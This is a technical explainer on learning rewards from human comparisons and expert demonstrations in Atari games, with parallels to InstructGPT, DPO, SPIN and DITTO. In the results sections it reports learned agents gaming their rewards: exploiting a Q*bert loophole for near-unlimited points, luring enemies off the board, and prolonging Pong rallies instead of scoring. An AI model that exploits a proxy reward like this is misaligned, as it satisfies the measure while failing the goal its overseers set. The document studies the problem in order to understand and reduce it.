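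An additional penalty on the square of the predicted rewards keeps them near zero unless the comparisons support other values. The researchers also add random noise to the input images and randomly switch off some of the network's channels during training (dropout), so that the reward model cannot depend on an exact pattern of pixels. The last safeguard inside the network is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

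The remaining safeguard deals with mistakes by the annotator. The loss treats 10% of answers as random by replacing *P* with 0.9*P* + 0.05. In the Seaquest example this lowers the probability only from 0.69 to 0.67, but it matters much more when the reward model is confident and the annotator makes a mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and she picks the lower one, the loss without the correction is about 10, as much as 27 pairs like the Seaquest one. With the correction, no single answer can add more than −ln 0.05 = 3.0. Half of all random answers are right, so the assumption corresponds to an error rate of 5%. The human annotators in the 2018 experiments got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong, so the allowance was, if anything, slightly too small.

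### Why the reward has a standard deviation of 0.05

Comparisons don't determine how large the rewards should be. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because both clips gain the same amount. Doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities, but if the annotator is consistent, wider gaps always lower the loss. The size of the rewards therefore depends mostly on the penalties and the length of training, which are unrelated to the game.

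The agent, however, is very sensitive to the size of its rewards. Every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues shift and rescale the reward model's output so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 across the annotation buffer. Christiano and colleagues had used the same standard deviation because it let them keep the learning rate and other settings that worked with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues say they chose it by experiment and that it is important for stable training. They also tried to make the agent less sensitive with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the spread of possible future rewards instead of only their average, but could not get it to train stably.

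The reward scale also determines how much the demonstrations affect training. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned a reward of 0.05, one standard deviation above the mean, at every step would have an action value of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. The large-margin loss pushes the value of the expert's action to exceed the others by 1, which is a fifth of that value. If the rewards were 100 times larger, a margin of 1 would have little effect.

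Setting the mean reward to zero is harmless only because the agent never sees a game end. Adding a constant *c* to every reward therefore adds 100*c* to every action value and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the agent did see games end, a positive constant would encourage it to stay alive and a negative one would encourage it to die quickly.

### The training protocol

The reward model needs clips of the agent's play, while part of the agent's own training needs rewards. Ibarz and colleagues get around this circularity by pretraining the agent twice. The protocol runs as follows:

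1. The expert records three to nine playthroughs of the game.
2. The agent trains on the recordings for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random values, so the Q-learning losses are mostly noise and the agent learns mainly from the large-margin loss.
3. The agent plays the game, and the system stores this play as the initial trajectories.
4. The system draws 500 random pairs of 25-step clips from the initial trajectories.
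5. The annotator compares the clips in each pair, and the answers go into the annotation buffer.
6. In some runs, the system adds 1,000 automatic labels, each of which prefers a demonstration clip to an agent clip.
7. The reward model trains on the annotation buffer for 50,000 batches.
8. The agent trains on the recordings again, this time for 60,000 batches and with predicted rewards that mean something.
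9. The main loop begins and runs for 500 iterations. In each one, the agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward while the reward model stays fixed. The system then draws new random pairs of clips from that play, the annotator compares them, and the reward model trains for 6,250 batches on everything in the buffer.

Step 8 is necessary because DQfD's one-step and n-step losses need a reward for every recorded step. Those rewards are random in step 2, so an agent that started playing right after that step could lose what it had copied, just as an agent pretrained only on imitation could. The short first round only has to make the agent good enough to produce clips worth comparing.

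The synthetic oracle labels clips at the end of each iteration, whereas human annotators labelled theirs about every six hours, during which the agent completed around 12 iterations. At that pace a full run takes more than ten days, and the agent can play over a million steps before its latest behaviour is used to train the reward model.

After the initial 500 comparisons, the annotator receives pairs at a declining rate, roughly proportional to 5 / (*T* + 5), where *T* is the number of steps played so far, in millions. If the remaining 6,300 comparisons are spread over the run this way, the annotator receives about 52 in the first iteration, half as many per iteration after 5 million steps, and about 5 in the last iteration. Half of the 6,300 arrive in the first 11.6 million steps, less than a quarter of the run. Ibarz and colleagues also tried schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth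 as many comparisons.

| Schedule | Initial comparisons | Total comparisons | Steps covered, at most | Share of 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 | 6,800 | 340,000 | 0.68% |
| Half | 250 | 3,400 | 170,000 | 0.34% |
| Quarter | 125 | 1,700 | 85,000 | 0.17% |
| Sixth | 83 | 1,133 | 56,650 | 0.11% |

The coverage figures count 50 steps per comparison and are upper limits because randomly chosen clips can overlap. Even on the full schedule, the annotator watches about 6.3 hours of play out of more than 900. For the other 99% of the agent's experience, the network estimates the reward based on similar-looking moments.

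### Why the comparisons continue

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, although it would be simpler because the annotator could finish in a day or two and the reward would stay the same for the whole run. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that its early play never contained, so a reward model trained only on that play captures just part of the true reward. In Pong, such agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Ibarz and colleagues later found worse failures with frozen reward models.

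Collecting comparisons at a falling rate is a compromise, because the reward model has to be reasonable early, or the agent will learn the wrong things from it, but it also has to keep up with the agent. Christiano and colleagues emphasised recent behaviour by training only on the last 3,000 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison and sampled from them equally, so their reward model also kept training on the agent's early mistakes.

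Updating the reward during training keeps changing the agent's goal. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, partly because these had worked well with changing rewards. An agent based on DQN looks more vulnerable because its replay buffer reaches back over ten iterations of play, but recomputing the rewards for every batch keeps them current.

Ibarz and colleagues compared a DQN agent with a policy-gradient agent on the six games the studies share, both trained on comparisons without demonstrations. The DQN agent, with 6,800 comparisons, scored about 100 in Breakout and 1,600 in Enduro, while the policy-gradient agent, with 5,500, scored 20 and 0. The policy-gradient agent scored far higher in Beamrider (10,000 against 3,000) and Q\*bert (13,000 against 5,800). The numbers of comparisons differ slightly, but learned rewards evidently work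 with either kind of algorithm, and the best choice depends on the game.

### Design choices that failed

Ibarz and colleagues used a single network as the reward model and chose the pairs for annotators to compare at random. Christiano and colleagues had instead trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data, drawn ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and shown annotators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This could avoid using comparisons on pairs that show nothing of interest, but it made performance worse in some of their tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice in their setting and slowed down the reward model's updates.

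Sharing weights between the agent and the reward model destabilised training, and so did copying weights from the agent into the reward model. Sharing had seemed plausible because both must learn from scratch to recognise the same objects, such as submarines and skulls. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the same failure with text and attributed it to an imbalance in the data, with at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. Training long enough on the small set to keep the reward model accurate made it overfit. The imbalance in Atari is far greater, with 6,800 comparisons against 50 million steps, so the same explanation probably applies.

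Ibarz and colleagues tried semi-supervised training, in which a network also learns from unlabeled examples, since every screen the agent sees can serve as one. They used a leading method of the time, which trains a network to agree with an averaged copy of itself. It hardly reduced the number of comparisons needed, and it made training less stable. One explanation they suggest is that such methods work by making predictions for similar images alike, but two nearly identical frames, one just before a shot hits and one as it hits, can deserve very different rewards.

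Ibarz and colleagues also tried giving the reward model the agent's action along with the screen. This did not improve performance, perhaps because the effect of an action shows up on the screen a moment later, usually within the same clip. Reusing layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, made learning from comparisons slightly more efficient in a few games, and so did using layers with random weights. They judged the gain too small to count as a success.

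### The same order in language-model training

OpenAI later used the same sequence of imitation, comparisons, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, a family of language models that follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to the Atari and robotics work, and Jan Leike worked on both projects. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model pretrained on internet text, to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the imitating model to give answers with higher predicted reward.

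The loss was almost the same as in Atari, but Ouyang and colleagues left out the allowance for random answers. They split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The probability of preferring an answer with a reward of 1.2 to one with 0.4 is again 0.69.

Ziegler and colleagues had already used comparisons to train language models in 2019, usually without the imitation stage. Their summarising model, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the article. When they started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries, whole-sentence copying fell from 98% to 30% on one set of news articles and from 71% to 6% on a set of Reddit posts. The demonstrations therefore changed what the model learned from the comparisons in language too. The contractors still preferred the models that copied, perhaps because checking for copied sentences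 is a quick way to judge a summary's accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues also found a reason to prefer comparisons over ratings when people judge a model while it trains. In an early version of their system, contractors rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they adjusted to the model's changing output.

Imitation still comes first in current practice. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on prompts and answers, as a form of behavioural cloning from expert demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues use the same term for their own first pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that developers commonly do preference training after supervised fine-tuning because this order makes training more stable and the final model better. The later stages have changed more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from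 Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) treats the 2022 recipe as only one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Its starting point is a formula that expresses the reward of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* through the language model's own probabilities:

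*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β ln *Z*(*x*)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, β is a constant and *Z* depends only on the prompt. When this reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt, the *Z* terms cancel and only the probabilities remain, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) gives β = 0.1 for a European Portuguese language model. At that setting, a predicted preference of 0.69 means that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is about 3,000 times what it was under the reference model, which is a small change per word for answers of a few hundred words.

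This shortcut would not work for the Atari comparisons. Two clips of play usually begin in different situations, so their *Z* terms don't cancel. The different starting situations also make the clips harder for people to compare. One clip may look better only because the agent was already in a good position, so Christiano and colleagues had to tell their contractors to ignore how the agent got there.

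Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes the need for an annotator instead. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which training starts from the fine-tuned model and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This is closer to DQfD, where the agent saw the score, than to the 2018 method. As in Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be too sparse to learn from, because a model that never produces a correct answer receives only zeros. A good imitation stage makes the first successes likely, as the expert's recordings did.

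### Where the analogy fails

These language models were trained on far more data than the Atari agents. *Instella* (2025) fine-tunes a language model with 3 billion parameters on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses, while the Atari agents had at most nine recorded playthroughs per game. AMALIA's preference training used 478,000 pairs, about 70 times the 6,800 in the longest Atari schedule. Language model developers can reuse prompts and answers that other people have made, but comparisons of Seaquest clips are useful only for Seaquest.

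Demonstrations also play a different role in language models than in Atari. A language model has learned most of its abilities before it is trained on demonstrations, and according to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches it the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions. An Atari network starts from random weights, so before it plays, it can learn about the game only from a few recordings. This difference may also explain why copying weights into the reward model failed in Atari but is normal in language. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a copy of the model trained on demonstrations, which had already learned language. The Atari agent's layers had learned little worth copying at the start, and they kept changing afterwards.

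The tasks also differ. InstructGPT read one prompt and wrote one answer, and the reward model gave the whole answer a single score. In Atari, the reward model scores every step, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, and a mistake may not lose the agent points until thousands of steps later. This difference is smaller than it was in 2022, because language models that call tools over many steps face something more like a game.

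InstructGPT also stayed closer to its starting point. Its training subtracted a penalty from the reward for every departure from the imitating model's probabilities:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*)]

where π_SFT is the imitating model. Ziegler and colleagues explain that such a penalty keeps the model in the range where the reward model's predictions are valid. Lambert calls the learned reward a proxy at best and says that optimising it therefore requires this kind of restraint. The large-margin loss in DQfD is weaker, since it applies only to the expert's recorded situations and leaves the agent free everywhere else. The Atari method relies instead on following the agent with new comparisons, in 500 rounds.

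Language researchers have also collected comparisons during training. Ziegler and colleagues did so continuously, and contractors preferred the resulting summaries about two times out of three over those of a model whose comparisons all came from the original language model. Continuous collection made no difference for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. The system was also hard to debug, and bad answers from contractors often reached the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, with a fixed reward model during each round of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models trained by imitation and only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

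Finally, Atari has a hidden score that a good reward model should reproduce, and most language tasks have nothing comparable. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two annotators trying to follow a game score, with a 5% error rate each, would agree about 90% of the time. Much of the disagreement over text probably reflects real differences in preference that more careful annotators would not remove.

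## Turning demonstrations into comparisons

So far the expert's recordings have trained only the agent, while the reward model has learned from the annotator's comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues also trained the reward model on the recordings. If the expert plays better than the agent, a program can generate comparisons between them without asking the annotator.

### Automatic labels

The system draws 500 pairs of clips from the pretrained agent's first play. It matches each of these 1,000 clips with a random 25-step clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration clip as the winner. The reward model therefore starts with 1,500 comparisons, of which the annotator made 500. At 750 comparisons an hour, the other 1,000 would have taken her 80 minutes. The system generates these 1,000 comparisons only once, so they make up 13% of the 7,800 comparisons by the end of a full run.

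Automatic labels are most useful where the annotator's answers contain little information. In Montezuma's Revenge, many of the oracle's answers are ties, but an automatic label always has a winner. The 1,000 random demonstration clips also cover about three quarters of that game's recordings, so the reward model can learn to value rooms the agent has never reached. In Private Eye, which has the second-shortest set of recordings, the clips cover about 90%. Automatic labels raised scores in both games.

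The method assumes that every demonstration clip is better than every clip of the early agent. For whole games this is usually safe. In Seaquest, the pure imitator of Hester and colleagues scored 196 points, while the expert's worst recorded game scored 56,510. But a clip lasts only 1.7 seconds, and the assumption can fail in several ways:

- The expert's submarine may be crossing empty water while the agent's happens to hit a fish. The oracle would prefer the agent's clip.
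- The expert may be bad at the game. In Pong, her clips show more points lost than won.
- The expert may not know the best tactic. In Breakout, a strong player opens a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic labels lowered the agent's score.

The allowance for random answers limits the damage, but it treats errors as random, and these errors all favour the expert. The reward model could also fit the labels without learning anything about the game if recorded and played screens differed systematically, as they did when the black rectangle over the score was misaligned.

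The program only labels demonstrations as better than the agent's first clips, so the labels stay valid when the agent later overtakes the expert.

Ibarz and colleagues also asked annotators to compare two demonstration clips, hoping to teach the reward model about more parts of the game. This did not change performance. One likely reason is that the expert's games were too similar in quality. Her five games of Montezuma's Revenge all scored between 32,300 and 34,900.

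### The likeness to adversarial imitation

Ibarz and colleagues describe automatic labels as closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. In GAIL, the agent's policy produces the imitations and the expert's recordings are the real examples. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) gives the objective as:

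min over π, max over *D*: E_agent[ln *D*(*s*, *a*)] + E_expert[ln(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] − λ*H*(π)

*D*(*s*, *a*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the agent, and *H*(π) measures how random the policy is. Training the discriminator pushes *D* towards 1 on the agent's steps and towards 0 on the expert's. Policy training then uses −ln *D* as the reward, which favours steps where *D* is low.

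Automatic labels train the reward model to pick out the expert's clip from a pair, much as GAIL trains its discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. But GAIL keeps updating the discriminator against the latest policy. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, the discriminator's output *D* would be 0.5 everywhere and the reward would no longer favour any behaviour over another, so GAIL cannot push the agent beyond the expert. Ibarz and colleagues stop making automatic labels after the first batch, and later labels record which of the agent's own clips is better. They credit this direct feedback with letting their agents surpass the expert in two games.

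### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

GAIL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Most such methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, since every behaviour is then optimal. Their method, T-REX, instead looks for a reward that gives better demonstrations strictly higher totals, which rules out the zero reward.

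The researchers used 12 full games of each Atari title, played by agents at different stages of training and ranked by score. Twelve games give 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network, so T-REX compares short clips instead. It picks two games, takes a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as better. It repeats this 6,000 times and trains a reward model on the results. The network and the preference formula are almost the same as in the 2018 work. The reward model then stays fixed while a new agent trains on it for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm.

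Like automatic labels, these labels can be wrong for individual clips, because a good game has weak moments. Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring the clip from the better game to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise T-REX might label the opening of a good game as better than a late stage of a poor one, when the poor game had got further. The rule also favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, agents trained on short clips scored no points, so the researchers used whole games with most of the frames removed.

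T-REX doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took, so it could in principle learn from video alone. It needs a roughly correct ranking of the demonstrations, though in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues also replaced the ranking with the order in which a learning agent had produced the demonstrations, assuming that later attempts were better. On simulated robots, this mostly worked about as well as the true ranking.

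### D-REX: making the ranking with noise

Many collections of demonstrations have no ranking, or contain games too similar to rank. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) create a ranking by deliberately making an imitator play worse. Their method, D-REX, works as follows on Atari:

1. Train a policy to imitate ten unranked demonstrations.
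2. Let this policy play 20 games at each of five noise levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε.
3. Rank every game with less noise above every game with more noise. The 100 games give 4,000 ranked pairs.
4. Train a reward model on the ranked games using T-REX, then train a new agent on the predicted reward.

Events that are common in the less noisy games are probably good, and events that become more common with noise are probably bad. If something happens equally often at every noise level, it doesn't need to affect the predicted reward.

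Brown and colleagues derive how quickly play should deteriorate. If the imitator picks the best action with probability β, the expected number of mistakes in a game of *T* steps is approximately

*T* × (1 − β(1 − ε))

An imitator that is right 60% of the time would make about 412 mistakes in 1,000 steps at the lowest noise level, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The derivation assumes that there are many possible actions, each situation has one best action, and earlier mistakes don't affect later situations. The last assumption is false in any real game, but scores still fell almost steadily with noise in all seven Atari games tested.

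D-REX therefore needs an imitator that plays clearly better than chance. Otherwise, performance is about the same at every noise level and the ranking contains no information. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. This could happen if the imitator gets stuck against a wall, where a few random moves would help it. The paper's rival method instead estimates how skilled the different demonstrators are.

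Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned reward is certain to produce an agent better than the demonstrator:

*J*(best policy) − *J*(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

*J* is the expected discounted reward under the true reward function. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from that of the best policy, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward for any single situation. The demonstrator's shortfall must exceed the sum of the two terms on the right. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 200 times the largest reward error, so an error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of more than 2. This condition is demanding and is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor. It is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may still surpass the demonstrator when the condition is not met.

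### Results on Atari

The table below compares the two methods with the 2018 method of Ibarz and colleagues, run with automatic labels and the full 6,800 comparisons. The demonstrations differ, so each newer method has a column for its best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 4,100 |
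| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 500 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | – |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. Both papers report the best of three training runs, which makes the methods look better than an average run would. GAIL, trained on demonstrations from the same source as T-REX's, beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders.

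The most striking scores, in Q\*bert, are also the least convincing. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and its learned reward matched the true score poorly. Across the other six Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 39% on average.

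In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games without a clear winner. D-REX did worse there than its demonstrator, and worse than an agent that received one point for every step it stayed in play. In the other games, D-REX did better than agents trained with this reward, so it had learned more than how to survive.

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with the 2018 method. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and lower in Beamrider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. They emphasise that T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons, and that the 2018 demonstrations were on average 38 times better. Both points are fair, but the comparison favours T-REX in some respects. Each of the 66 comparisons is between two entire games, which take far longer to judge than two 1.7-second clips. The ranking also came from the true score, so it contained no mistakes.

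To test human rankings, Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare videos of the games, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These rankings agreed with the game score on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

T-REX did worst in games where exploration is hard. It scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when Brown and colleagues gave it recordings of novice human players, the best of whom had scored 2,600. They attribute this to the need to navigate mazes and balance several goals. Another probable cause is that T-REX uses demonstrations only to learn a reward, not to imitate, so its agent starts with random play.

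Both 2019 methods also keep the reward model fixed while the agent trains. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that this can fail when the agent reaches situations that the demonstrations don't contain. Ibarz and colleagues address this problem by continuing to collect comparisons.

### Demonstrations against a language model's own answers

In language-model training, comparisons can also be generated automatically by pairing an answer from a dataset with the model's own answer to the same prompt and labeling the dataset answer as better. Automatic labels were only a small supplement in the Atari work, but two methods from 2024 use this language-model version as their only source of comparisons.

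*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that starts from a model already trained to imitate a dataset. In each round, the current model answers prompts from the dataset, then learns to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, using a loss very similar to that of direct preference optimisation. The improved model then writes the losing answers for the next round. SPIN is much closer to GAIL than the Atari labels are, because its comparisons change as the model improves.

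SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which the model had already trained. Training for longer by ordinary imitation added less than one point. One round of SPIN matched a version of the same model that had also trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and a second round surpassed it.

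The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and approached zero by the fourth, as the researchers' theory predicts. They prove that, under certain conditions, training stops only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. The winner and loser of each pair are then equally good on average, so the labels are no better than random. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset therefore limits performance. They call the winning answers human, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues in this dataset, so the limit here was the quality of those models' answers.

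SPIN needs tens of thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted to adapt a model to one person's writing with fewer than ten. Their method, DITTO, draws explicitly on T-REX and D-REX. It first trains the model briefly to imitate the demonstrations, then repeatedly samples new answers and updates the model by preference optimisation. The comparisons come from a ranking of everything produced so far:

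demonstrations ≥ latest model's answers ≥ previous model's answers ≥ … ≥ first model's answers

In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with the latest model's answer, 20% pair one with an older model's answer, and 10% pair a newer model's answer with an older one's. With so few demonstrations, training only on comparisons that the demonstrations win would make every other answer less likely and lead to overfitting. The comparisons between models reduce overfitting by penalising early answers more than recent ones. This approach relies on the model improving with each update, much like T-REX's ranking of attempts by time. Shaikh and colleagues cannot guarantee that it will improve but found that it usually did.

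On datasets of writing by particular authors, DITTO's win rate averaged 11 percentage points higher than ordinary imitation's and 20 points higher than SPIN's. In a study with 16 people who edited emails drafted by GPT-4 into their own style, DITTO beat the participants' own prompts by 28 points. Shaikh and colleagues also found that collecting demonstrations from an individual for DITTO was about ten times more sample-efficient than collecting comparisons.

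The assumption that demonstrations are best is easier to defend here than in Atari. Shaikh and colleagues define the goal as the preferences of the person who supplied the examples, so an email she wrote in her own style is close to optimal by definition. A Breakout score doesn't depend on the player's style, and an expert who never tunnels behind the wall plays below the best possible level. Preferring dataset answers to a model's own is also risky when answers can be right or wrong, because the model may already solve some problems that the dataset's author got wrong.

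## What demonstrations added in nine Atari games

To measure what the expert demonstrations added, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with and without them and compared the agents on the hidden game score.

### The experiment

Six of the nine games come from the 2017 study of comparisons. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. Space Invaders, the seventh game in that study, was left out only because the researchers had no recordings of it.

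They compared four set-ups:

- imitation only, in which the agent learns from the recordings and does no reinforcement learning
- comparisons only, which is the 2017 method with a DQN agent and no recordings
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

Each of the three set-ups with comparisons ran three times on each of four schedules, which used 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. Over nine games, that makes 324 training runs and about 1.06 million comparisons. A person judging 750 an hour would need about 1,400 hours, so the synthetic oracle did nearly all the judging. In a few extra runs, human contractors replaced the oracle, and the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in three.

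Because the agent never sees a game end, the oracle counts the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong. The agent can learn about this penalty only through the comparisons.

The table shows average scores after 50 million steps on the full schedule. The column for demonstrations and comparisons includes automatic labels. The scores for random play and for an average human come from *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), which uses "average human" to mean the human scores in earlier literature.

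| Game | Random play | Average human | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | DQfD with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 255 | 16,926 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 30 | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 82 | 860 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 1,580 | 30,826 | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 25 | 4,753 | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
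| Pong | −18 | 15 | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 663 | 69,571 | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 183 | 13,455 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 216 | 42,055 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In seven games, the agent scored lower with a learned reward than DQfD did with the true score. The drop was about a fifth in Beamrider, a third or slightly more in Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert and Enduro, two thirds in Hero, and nearly the whole score in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface for air.

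Ibarz and colleagues call this comparison unfair to their method, because the oracle judged less than 1% of the agent's experience while DQfD received a reward at every step. They write that DQfD would do very poorly if it saw the reward in only 1% of steps, though they don't report the scores. The objection is reasonable but proves little, because DQfD has no reward model to fill in the missing rewards and was never designed for that situation.

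### Where demonstrations made the difference

Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge on any schedule. A rough calculation shows why. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. A random player would therefore earn about 100 rewards in 50 million steps. But the clips that the oracle judges on the full schedule cover at most 0.68% of the steps, so on average they would include fewer than one of those rewards. The reward model would have almost no evidence that keys are good.

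With demonstrations, the agent averaged 3,000 points, which is less than a tenth of the demonstrator's score but respectable for an agent trained without access to the game score. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a standard policy-gradient agent trained on the true score, with no help in exploring, reached 2,497 after about ten times as much play.

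Private Eye was the other game in which comparisons alone achieved nothing, and the only one in which adding comparisons to demonstrations seriously hurt performance. Hester and colleagues' pure imitator had scored 43,048, and reinforcement learning on the true score had not improved on it. Most pairs of clips in Private Eye are ties, so the reward model probably learned little more than noise, and an agent that maximises noise drifts away from the good play it has copied. With automatic labels, the agent scored 52,000, more than DQfD achieved using the true score.

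In Hero, more comparisons did not help an agent trained without demonstrations. An agent trained with both demonstrations and automatic labels scored 35,000, slightly more than an average human.

Q\*bert is not usually considered hard to explore, but demonstrations helped there too. An agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule beat an agent with six times as many comparisons and no demonstrations. The size of this gain depends on the baseline, though. The policy-gradient agent of the 2017 study scored 13,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, while the DQN agent needed demonstrations and automatic labels to reach 14,000. Demonstrations may have partly made up for a weakness of DQN in this game.

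In all four games, the score rose with the number of comparisons as long as the agent had demonstrations. The demonstrations take the agent to places where something happens, and clips from those places are worth comparing. So the two kinds of feedback complement each other in these games.

### Where they did little or did harm

In Pong, a few synthetic comparisons were enough in every set-up, so demonstrations could add nothing. Ibarz and colleagues found no significant benefit from demonstrations in Beamrider, Breakout or Seaquest either, and possibly some harm in Seaquest.

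Small score differences in these games are weak evidence because each result averages only three runs. Without demonstrations, doubling the comparisons from 3,400 to 6,800 lowered the score from 4,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q\*bert. Breakout scores are especially noisy because they depend on whether a run discovers how to tunnel behind the wall. The learning algorithm can matter more than demonstrations do. In Beamrider, the 2017 policy-gradient agent scored 10,000 without demonstrations, more than twice the score of the DQN agent that had them.

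Demonstrations did the clearest harm in Enduro, where the agent scored 1,600 without them and 1,200 with them. Extra comparisons raised its score only when it had no demonstrations. The expert averaged 641, so the agent soon drove better than she did, but the large-margin loss kept pushing the value of her actions above all others in every recorded situation.

As a remedy, Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the large-margin loss during training, so that the expert would guide the agent only early on. This raised scores in Enduro, as they had hoped, but in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the agent's performance fell as the loss faded.

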